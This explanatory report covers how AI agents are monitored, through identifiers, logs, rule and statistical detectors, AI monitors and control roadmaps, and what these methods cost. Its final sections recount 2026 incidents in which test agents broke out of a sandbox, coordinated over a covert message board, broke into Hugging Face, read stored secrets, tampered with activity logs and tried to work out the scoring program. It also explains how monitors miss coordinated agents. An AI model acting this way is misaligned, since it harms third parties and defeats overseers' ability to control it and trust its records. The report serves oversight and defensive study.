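# Monitoring AI agents in shared physical and digital spaces: detection and privacy trade-offs

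## Who can watch an AI agent and what each watcher sees

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing a website, running code or moving a machine, with little step-by-step direction. Agents now shop, fill in forms, write software and post messages on services built for people, and some steer robots and cars through public streets. Monitoring an agent means examining its activity, live or afterwards, so that somebody can step in when it goes wrong or work out who was responsible. The monitor may be a simple rule, a program, a second AI model or a person.

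AI systems have different degrees of agency. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places an image classifier, which only labels pictures, near the bottom of the scale and a language model that can plan and book a holiday well above it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, includes a system only if it can work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things outside the chat window and cope with vague instructions. A script that reloads a clinic's booking page every minute doesn't meet these criteria. It is a bot, the term for any program that automates tasks online, and most statistics about machines on the web are about bots.

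Someone who monitors agents may want to know whether a visitor is a machine, whose machine it is, or whether it is doing something it should not. Answering one of these questions often does not answer the others. A search engine's crawler is openly a machine, has a known owner and does no harm. But an agent that checks out quickly after browsing a shop may be a customer's assistant or a fraud operation, and the behaviour can be identical in both cases, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). The same company, which sells bot detection, found that many requests bearing the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity crawlers did not come from those companies' infrastructure, so a label alone does not prove ownership. Identification still matters, because a clinic with a hundred false bookings needs to know whom to call. A vice president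 at Thales (2026), a French defence and cybersecurity group, therefore goes too far in claiming that "the challenge is no longer identifying bots" and that what matters is what they are doing.

### One booking, five watchers

Suppose a patient tells her agent to book a dermatology appointment for next week after four o'clock and pay the deposit. The agent reads her calendar, opens a clinic's website, enters her name, date of birth and reason for the visit, and pays by card. But it also pastes her whole medication list from a notes app into the box for the reason for her visit. And it mistakenly books a second appointment at another clinic, pays a deposit there too, and never cancels it. Who could notice these two mistakes?

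If an agent runs on the phone, it has to go through the operating system to read the calendar or open the notes app, so the system can record each access. If the agent works by tapping through other apps, the contents of the screen also pass through the system. These records don't show the agent's purpose, and looking up one drug in the notes can leave the same record as copying the entire list. Other agents run elsewhere. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for instance, works in a virtual browser on a computer that OpenAI hosts, so the phone handles little more than encrypted traffic between an app and a server. The operating system can access the personal data of the patient and of everyone in her contacts and calendar, though none of it has to leave the device.

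The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, has by far the best view because all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through its systems by default, as Chan and colleagues stress. It could catch both mistakes. But it lacks information from outside the session, such as whether the patient wanted the clinic to have her medication list, whether the second clinic turned somebody away, and what she does through another company's agent. If her agent starts further agents to do parts of the job, the deployer may lose track of those too; in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for telling when that has happened. The deployer's access also means that it handles her health details in readable form, alongside the names of people who share her calendar, though it can choose not to store this information.

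The network operator, meaning the mobile carrier or the owner of the Wi-Fi, sees much less. Encryption hides the pages and forms, but it commonly leaves the site's name, the time and the volume of data exposed. The operator can't recognise either mistake but can see that someone on the connection visited two skin clinics. On an employer's Wi-Fi, this reveals a fair amount to the employer. On a home connection, the visitor could be anyone in the household. With a hosted agent, the local network operator can't see even these visits, because they start from the deployer's data centre.

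The clinic's website receives the form itself, so the clinic holds the medication list but cannot tell that the patient never meant to send it. Neither clinic can see the duplicate booking, because each sees only its own appointment. A site operator (whoever runs the website) also sees the visitor's network address, the pace of the clicks and the User-Agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser. If that string does not identify the agent, the clinic has to infer from technical traces and behaviour that the visitor is a machine, and must collect those traces from every visitor, including patients who have never used an agent. Agents already reach parts of sites where identifying them matters. In 2025, on the sites of HUMAN Security's customers, 8.8% of agents' activity was on account pages, 5% on login steps and 2.3% on checkout.

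The last watcher, the payment firm, sees two deposits to two dermatology clinics, made minutes apart on one card, and a fraud rule might well stop the second. It does not see the appointment, the form or the patient's instruction, and it cannot tell whether a person or an agent entered the card number unless somebody attaches a marker to the payment. It also holds records of the cardholder's purchases across many merchants, and the cardholder may be the patient's mother. The deployer and the payment firm can catch the double booking because they see activity across sites, which also makes their records sensitive.

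People can see that a delivery robot on a pavement is a machine, and a logo may show whose it is. But its cameras film bystanders, who neither run nor use the robot, and the footage normally goes to the company that operates it. A pedestrian who has to step into the road to get round the robot can see the misconduct but has no access to the footage.

### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

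Chan and colleagues use the word "visibility" for information about who uses agents, and where, why and how, and they examine three ways to get it.

The simplest is the agent identifier, a mark or credential that shows others they are dealing with an agent and, if it is specific enough, whose agent it is. Its designer must decide which outputs carry it (every message, or only significant ones such as purchases), who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. An attached "agent card" can also list the agent's underlying system, its permissions and the people answerable for it. With an identifier on the booking, the clinic would know that software filled in the form and could ask the patient to confirm the medication list.

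Real-time monitoring examines activity as it happens and can block it. The deployer does not have to store anything, just as a messaging app can delete abusive messages without keeping anyone's chats. The monitor can catch only what it can recognise immediately, so it suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on second deposits without the user's approval. It can also pool information from many agents to detect harm that no single session reveals, such as the damage a thousand agents would do by each holding one spare slot.

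Activity logs are stored records of what an agent did, when, with which tools and for whom. They help with cases that seem harmless at first, such as the medication list, which might be discovered only when the patient asks why the clinic has it. Adding detail to a log helps investigators but also increases the risk to the user.

These measures all assume that the agent has a deployer. If a patient downloads a model and runs the agent on her own computer, there is no deployer, and the measures depend on her goodwill or on outsiders, such as the company that rents her computing power or a bank that refuses agents without a trusted identifier. Chan and colleagues think these outsiders could do a lot to enforce the measures, but also see a danger in relying on them. If agents act for people in much of daily life, information about agents is close to information about their users. It may also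 be easier to gather than information about people has ever been, because it all passes through a few intermediaries. A handful of firms dominate rented computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. And if useful services admit only agents from certified deployers, users have to accept those deployers' terms, even if those terms allow excessive logging. The paper therefore describes options without recommending that anyone adopt them immediately. In a shorter essay, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan suggests that it may sometimes be enough to record that an agent used a tool, without recording the inputs or outputs.

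Documented adoption has been limited since then. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented as of 31 December 2025, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and network addresses that let a site check a visitor's claimed identity, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Ten gave detailed traces of their actions, six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces, and twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had hit a limit.

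These numbers come from public documents and some correspondence with developers, not from product tests. A deployer may well run abuse monitors that it never describes, so the counts for monitoring and logs probably understate what deployers can see. The counts for identifiers are less open to this doubt, because people outside the company can't use an identifier they don't know about.

Some of the gap is a matter of principle. Perplexity, which makes the agentic browser Comet, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, and uses this argument to defend agents that ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site asks crawlers to stay out. On this view, the patient's agent has no more duty to identify itself to the clinic than her sister would when calling for her. The analogy holds for one booking but weakens when the same software can approach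 forty clinics in a minute.

### What the traffic figures count

Since deployers say so little, counting agents might help show how common they are. Thales reports that bots made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites, put bots at 57.6% of HTTP requests (single calls by a browser or program for a page or file) in June 2026.

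Both figures include bots that are not agents, such as search crawlers and the crawlers that collect text to train AI models. In December 2025, training crawlers produced 74% of the AI-driven traffic on the sites of HUMAN Security's customers, scrapers that fetch fresh information for AI products produced 24%, and agents produced 1.7%. AI-driven traffic is itself only part of automated traffic. The company's widely quoted growth figure for agent traffic, 7,851% in a year, starts from almost nothing. Agent traffic is certainly larger now, and HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports growth of 27% in August alone, but none of these figures suggests that agents produce close to half of web traffic.

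The figures also measure requests rather than people. A person who reads one page for ten minutes makes few requests, while a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, according to an engineer at IBM. The bot share depends just as much on which traffic is counted. PPC Land (2026) describes Cloudflare's figure, in which bots are the majority, as a share of HTML traffic, which covers web pages but leaves out the images, scripts and app data that make up much of the rest. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare data that puts the bot share of all HTTP requests at about 35% in August 2026.

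Cloudflare guesses whether each request comes from a bot or a human by scoring it from 1 to 99. According to its *Bot classes* page, scores of 1 to 29 count as bot traffic and scores of 30 or more count as human. Cloudflare would therefore count an agent that scores 40 in an ordinary browser as human, and a patient who scores 20 in an unusual browser as a bot. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) reports that agentic browsers routinely get past traditional filters, so the error is unlikely to be small for agent traffic.

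### How to score a detector

Any detector can miss its target or flag something else by mistake, and four standard measures describe how often these errors happen. In an invented example, a clinic's website runs a detector for agents and receives 1,000 sessions, 100 of them from agents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human sessions | 45 | 855 | 900 |
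| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of target cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100 agents, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 45 of 900 patients, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are targets, here 80 of 125, or 64%. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. For example, this detector flags only 5% of patients, but patients account for 45 of the 125 sessions it flags, or 36%.

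F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this example, the F1 score is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ 1.44, or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a detector can't score well by flagging everybody. Doing that here would give perfect recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 0.18. It is easier to get a high score on plain accuracy, the share of all sessions sorted correctly. The detector reaches 93.5%, but one that never flags anything still reaches 90%.

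F1 leaves out the 855 people the detector correctly did not flag, and it gives precision and recall equal weight, although a clinic may consider turning away a patient far worse than letting an agent through. The table also depends on what the clinic is looking for. If the clinic wants to catch double bookings rather than agents, most of the 80 correctly flagged agents become false alarms.

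## Deciding what counts as unusual and logging enough to notice it

An organisation can't tell whether an alert is a false alarm until it has written down what the agent may do. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that many organisations instead check their agents against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'". He uses the term "delegated-autonomy boundary" for the point at which an agent exceeds its authority, and argues that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against.

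In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) ask companies that train or test highly capable agents to state each task's scope and any restrictions in the agent's instructions. They define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies. An investigator can decide afterwards that an agent broke an implicit policy, but a program can't check an agent's actions against a policy that nobody wrote down.

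The agencies also treat an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, criticises this exclusion as a blind spot. It would be one for a monitor, because the patient's medication list reaches a stranger whether or not an attacker caused the leak, and the monitor usually can't tell at the time what prompted the agent to send it.

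### From an instruction to limits

"Book me a dermatology appointment next week after four and pay the deposit" is clear enough for a human assistant. It doesn't settle which calendar entries the agent may read, how large the deposit may be, what may go into the form or what to do if the first clinic is full. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a cheat sheet for security managers, sorts actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and sets the agent's independence separately for each. For the booking, the limits might look like this:

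| Class | What the agent may do alone | What triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Next week's calendar; the patient's name and date of birth | Opening any other app or week |
| Write | Add one calendar entry | A second entry, or a change to an old one |
| Send | Name, date of birth and a short reason, to one clinic | A second clinic, or a reason longer than 200 characters |
| Spend | One deposit of up to £50 | A second payment, or a larger one |
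| Delete | Nothing | Any deletion |

These limits catch both of the agent's mistakes. Opening the notes app breaks the read limit, the pasted medication list is too long, and the second deposit exceeds the deposit limit. The monitor can measure the length of the text without storing or interpreting it, so this check reveals very little about the patient. The limits also make the agent less convenient, because it now has to stop and ask her whenever the first clinic is full.

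The operator can enforce some limits instead of watching for violations. An agent without access to the notes app can't copy from it, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, with a list of permitted network destinations. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that restrictions can't replace monitoring because they work only for failures that somebody predicted. That is right in general, but a monitor that only checks a table like the one above is also limited to predicted failures.

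### Warning signs

The most useful sign is probably an agent trying another route after being refused, because a refusal makes the boundary explicit. Arora gives the example of an OpenAI agent that, while gathering public figures on medical spending, tried another way into Australia's Medicare website after the first one failed. He thinks the monitor should have treated this as a warning sign. Retrying after a timeout is ordinary, so the log has to record whether access was denied or the site wasn't working.

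An agent's use of a new tool or destination matters because nobody has reviewed that combination of capabilities. It is strong evidence of a problem for an agent that pays invoices from one supplier, but weak evidence for one that browses the web all day. Checking for new tools and destinations also won't catch an agent that uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose, which Arora lists among the behaviours that current systems are likely to miss.

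Permissions can also grow slowly. A booking agent might get access to email in March to read confirmations, to a payment card in May, and to the family's shared calendar in July. Each step is reasonable, but nobody approves the combination. The cheat sheet recommends putting an expiry date on the agent's independence. Unless an accountable person renews it, the agent goes back to asking for approval before it acts.

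Altered records are worth investigating even when the cause is innocent, because the monitor has lost its evidence. Few ordinary tasks require an agent to edit its own log, so checking for such edits should produce few false alarms. Coordination is harder to recognise, since a message between two agents may be a normal part of the job. The monitor should check whether the agents use a channel that the operator intended, and whether together they do something that no single agent was supposed to do.

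Several of these signs match categories that OpenAI now uses to test its own models, including bypassing explicit denials, exceeding permissions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents (OpenAI, *How we measure alignment*). None of the signs proves bad intent. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind analysed a million tasks by coding agents and that most of the flagged events did not come from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misread its instructions or was too eager to reach the user's goal.

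### Four ways to detect a departure

**Fixed rules** set a written limit for each class of action. The monitor checks each proposed action against its limit, then allows it, blocks it or raises an alert. These checks are fast and need little computation, and every alert can be explained by the rule that triggered it. A useful variant is the canary, a decoy such as a fake password file that no legitimate task requires. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies suggest canaries for detecting agents that have got outside their intended bounds. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) But rules miss whatever their author didn't foresee, so an agent that shortens the medication list to 190 characters would pass.

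**Statistical baselines** compare the agent with its own history. Suppose that in eight normal bookings it opened 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 13 pages.

1. The monitor calculates the mean: 80 ÷ 8 = 10 pages.
2. It calculates the standard deviation, a measure of how far bookings typically fall from the mean. The squared distances from 10 add up to 28. Dividing by 7, one less than the number of bookings, gives 4, and the square root of 4 is 2.
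3. It scores each new booking by its distance from the mean in standard deviations: z = (pages − 10) ÷ 2.
4. It raises an alert if z is above a chosen threshold. With a common choice of 3, this means more than 16 pages.

A booking in which the agent opens 19 pages scores 4.5 and triggers an alert, even though nobody wrote a rule about page counts. The agent could be stuck in a loop or searching sites it doesn't need. A booking in which the agent opens 11 pages and pastes the medication list into one of them scores only 0.5.

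Slow growth is also hard to detect, because many monitors update the baseline as they go, say from the last eight bookings. If every booking takes one page more than the one before, the newest is always 4.5 pages above the mean of the previous eight, whose standard deviation is about 2.45. It therefore scores about 1.8 every time, even when the agent has gone from 10 pages to 100. If the monitor keeps the original baseline, the agent crosses the limit at 17 pages, but a harmless redesign of the clinic's website can then set off alerts for weeks.

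Eight bookings are also too few for a reliable baseline, and an agent can behave differently after its developer updates the model. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) reports that NIST found no standard method for detecting drift in AI systems whose results vary from run to run. A record of how the patient's agent normally behaves also reveals the patient's own habits.

**Comparing action sequences** uses the order of events, which page counts don't record. The monitor reduces each session to a list of action types, counts how often one type has followed another in the past, and flags rare pairs. In an invented history of 1,000 refused page requests, the agent told the user about the problem 940 times, tried the same page again 58 times and looked for a different login twice. Refusals and logins are both common, but a search for another login followed only 0.2% of refusals.

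Flagging unusual sequences of actions can catch an agent that works around a refusal, even if each step is permitted. It misses harm done through a usual sequence, such as opening a form, filling it in and submitting it. It can also miss a sequence if the agent waits until the next day to continue or another agent takes the next step. Checking longer sequences helps but requires far more data. With 20 types of action, there are 400 possible pairs and 8,000 possible triples, most of which will never have appeared in the monitor's data.

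**A second AI model** can assess what an action means. The Indian Express describes a basic version from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the monitoring model reviews each action the agent proposes before the agent carries it out. If the action looks harmful, the system pauses and a person decides. Of the four methods, only this one could detect that a full medication list, however short, doesn't belong in a request for a skin appointment, but the model has to read the list to do so.

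METR found that such a monitor can fail because the harmful action falls outside the criteria, never reaches the monitor or gets past it, or because the human reviewer wrongly approves it. Arora adds that companies rarely give the monitoring model clear instructions on what to look for. A written boundary helps here too, because the operator can give the model the same table of limits that the fixed rules use.

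### How far to trust a model that watches a model

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, reports that one frontier agent now typically monitors another. UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published in December 2026, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as examples of what monitoring can detect. It cautions that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

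Monitorability depends on the agent as well as the monitor, so it can get worse even if the monitor stays the same. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked it in the institute's tests of frontier models before release. They found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. An operator therefore can't assume that a monitor's recall on last year's agent still holds for the current one. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) proposes using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

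Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors work better when they read this reasoning as well as the actions. Researchers from several AI companies and institutes warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, published in June 2026, is a plan for increasing monitoring as models improve. It covers agents within the company's own AI research organisation (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself*). The roadmap treats an agent as a possible insider threat, like a rogue employee who already has office access, and uses two scales.

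The detection levels, D1 to D4, rise with a model's ability to evade detection. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* lists monitoring of written reasoning, robust monitors, monitoring of actions and monitoring of activations, which are signals inside the model. The response levels, R1 to R3, rise with the harm a model could do. Google DeepMind can review transcripts of low-risk, reversible actions later and repair any damage, but it has to block the most dangerous actions, such as a major cyberattack, before they happen. In the booking example, a wrong calendar entry can wait for a review, but nobody can take back the medication list once it reaches the clinic.

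Shah and Flynn name three measures for the system: coverage (the share of traffic that the monitor examines), recall and time to response. An operator needs all three. If a monitor examines 70% of the traffic and recognises 80% of the misbehaviour in it, it catches 56% of all misbehaviour, assuming that misbehaviour is equally common in the rest. If the response then takes an hour, the deposit has already gone. The announcement gives no values for these measures, so it shows how DeepMind intends to judge its monitors but not how good they are. The company used what it learned from the million tasks to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor allows the company to respond to problems such as unintentional data deletion.

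### Normal agents, abnormal total

All these methods can fail if they look at one agent at a time. Suppose 400 agents book appointments at the same chain of clinics. As in the earlier example, each opens 10 pages on average, with a standard deviation of 2. One day each opens 11, and the extra page is a shared document where the agents leave notes for one another. Every agent scores 0.5, far below the threshold of 3.

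Together they should open 4,000 pages. If the agents vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √400 = 40 pages. They actually open 4,400, which is 400 too many, so the group scores 400 ÷ 40 = 10. In general, when every agent deviates by the same amount:

group score = individual score × √(number of agents)

At an individual score of 0.5, a group of 36 agents already reaches 3.

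The independence assumption fails if all the agents are busier on Mondays, because their page counts then rise and fall together and the total varies much more. If the counts were perfectly correlated, the total's standard deviation would be 400 × 2 = 800, and the group's score would drop back to 0.5. A change to the clinics' website could also add a page to every agent's count. It is therefore better to count something more specific, such as how many agents opened the same document when none of them needed it for a booking.

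Someone also has to be able to see all 400. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in a breach in July 2026, and Arora says that "individually, none looked suspicious". Those agents all belonged to one company, which could at least add up their activity. When agents from different companies work together, each company sees only its own agents' activity, and Arora knows of no good tools for this situation. Pooling the companies' records would help but would also make the records more sensitive.

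### What the log must contain

A monitor can only use what somebody recorded. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format that covers which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy protections in the format from the start. To support the four methods, each entry in the booking agent's log would need:

- the time, from a clock that the agent doesn't control;
- the agent, its model version, the user it works for and any agent that started it;
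- the limits in force at that moment, and who last changed them;
- the tool, the destination, and the type and amount of data;
- the result, with refusals recorded separately from technical failures.

The monitor needs a log of refusals to detect that an agent worked around one, and a record of which agent started which to add up a group's activity. The fourth item can be logged as "notes app, health data, 640 characters" without the medication list. That is enough to apply a rule or compare against a baseline, but a second AI model or an investigator may need the text itself.

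Some records have to exist before anything goes wrong. A talk abstract that NIST (2026) published for an event on AI incidents lists prompt logs, baselines for detecting drift, and an inventory of the tools that agents can use. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* notes that a log can still be useless in an incident if the data arrives late, lacks important details or has unreliable timestamps. There is no settled standard for agents yet. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still examining how logging practices should change for AI.

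The agent must not be able to edit the log. According to Arora, about one in five of the agents in the July breach tried to tamper with their activity records. One solution is to send all of an agent's traffic through a gateway that records each request before passing it on, and to give the agent no access to the gateway's storage. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such a monitored gateway for any network access an agent needs. The TechRadar piece also suggests checking the agent's own account against the logs of the systems it acts on. If the agent reports one deposit and the payment firm has recorded two, the mismatch counts as an alert.

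When a log is missing, it is hard to tell whether the agent was inactive or its activity went unrecorded. The agencies therefore want operators to have a shutdown policy for when monitors fail or are tampered with, The Vanguard USA reports.

### What logging and checking cost

Srikumar and Nguyen take the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the records becomes impractical. Checking them in real time takes additional computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an overhead of more than 20% for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's outputs for policy violations. That figure is for the first version, from early 2025, and is out of date. By July 2026, they write, Anthropic had cut the overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive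 one only on the small share that looks risky.

The arithmetic is simple:

overhead = cost of light check + share flagged × cost of full check

If the light check adds 0.5% overhead and flags 2% of traffic for the full check, which adds 23%, the total is 0.5 + 0.02 × 23, or about 1%. Only the 23% is a reported figure. The classifiers screen text, and a monitor that follows an agent through hours of tool use may add more overhead.

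Running the full check only on what the light check flags also lowers recall, because cases the light check misses never reach the full check. If each stage catches 90% of the bad cases that reach it, the two together catch 81%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, from probes of the model's internal activity that use little compute to an AI reviewer and then an agent that investigates. OpenAI partly addresses the loss of recall by sampling. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Its most sensitive training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

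In the example above, a 5% sample would roughly double the overhead, to about 2.1%, and raise recall by less than half a percentage point. It would mainly help the operator measure how much the lightweight layer misses. A reviewer would also read some sessions that gave no cause for suspicion.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend spending on monitoring according to risk, with more for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. They complain that engineering budgets currently determine how much monitoring an agent gets. Reviewing incidents afterwards can also be expensive. OpenAI's review of its recent agent incidents involves 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, even with AI doing part of the reading.

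## How the agent incidents of 2026 were noticed, and how late

In 2026 several AI developers found that their agents had entered computer systems without permission. OpenAI's incidents are the best documented, because the company published a long technical report and let outside researchers read its agents' transcripts. Anthropic and Meta have said their systems also got into places they shouldn't have been, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

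The table lists the incidents whose dates are known well enough to compare. The dates for the two July cases come from OpenAI's report. Those for Australia come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) covers the Anthropic case, which involved misconfigured evaluations. All delays are measured from the incident.

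| Incident | Who noticed first | What gave it away | Until the developer knew | Until those affected were told | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Stolen credentials that both companies had found | 9 days | 9 days, though Hugging Face already knew of the break-in | Hugging Face and some of its users |
| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | OpenAI | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Same day | Not applicable | OpenAI |
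| Australian Medicare statistics portal, June | OpenAI | Unconfirmed | At most 4 months | 2 to 4 months | Australian government; health data alleged |
| New South Wales government website, June | OpenAI | A review of old records | 3 to 4 months | 2 to 3 days after that | State government (bushfire data) |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Anthropic | Unconfirmed | At most 4 months | Unconfirmed; public on 30 July | Three organisations |

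California sued OpenAI over such incidents on 16 November. Inc. Russia reports that the suit also mentions RubyGems (a public library of code packages), the Wikimedia Foundation and a site called DseWiki. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to contain them.

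The 898 exercises include 198 that no model has ever solved, and many agents that were stuck on one of these looked for a way to cheat. They used a service meant for installing software as a message board, and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked.

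People at OpenAI had at least three chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an early message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Agents were still doing so in June.

On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for open entry points on a network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They recognised that agents were using the software service as a message board and a route into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The first break-in at Hugging Face came 14 days later.

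The third chance came late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Another alert followed, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July (UTC) agents reached the internet again by a different route. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, even though the responders on 27 June had identified it.

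The monitor flagged real misconduct on 27 June and 5 July, so both alerts would count as successes in a recall figure. Staff then failed to respond adequately, judging the first alert too minor and treating the second as a flaw to repair. OpenAI's measures after 5 July closed particular holes but left the agents with a reason to look for others. The unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, so removing them might have done more.

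### What the monitors were never shown

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on internal coding agents rather than research tests like this one. NPR reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

The missing reasoning would have been unusually informative, because a monitor wouldn't have had to infer much from it. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk and colleagues quote one that wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the message board. Agents also joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

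Simply counting messages between agents would have been less useful. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

The company says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and the report gives no figure for the monitor's false alarms. An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had again let the test continue. A new rule addresses this problem more directly, because teams that receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

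Responders can take the right action but take it too late. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about agents attacking the company's own infrastructure, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

It is unclear from the two reports how far the agents managed to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found at least one successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These were all small in scale, and in each the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI keeps a second record that the agents couldn't access.

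### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack, but the investigation led staff to files that the agents had stored with an outside company, including Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Until the two companies shared their findings, Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI hadn't connected its records of the agents to the break-in.

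The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different account, stating that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a reconstruction from a talk by OpenAI, likewise traces the discovery to the exchange about credentials. If OpenAI's report is accurate, the complaint overstates the point, because the company noticed by itself that agents were attacking its own systems and learned only from Hugging Face's answer that they had also attacked someone else.

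Wijk and colleagues can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI's investigation and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

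The agents took credentials, four private code repositories and some private dataset rows from Hugging Face. They also downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account and copied some private data into public datasets on the platform. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Hugging Face's staff and users, who had no part in the test, were therefore the most exposed.

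### The Australian government sites

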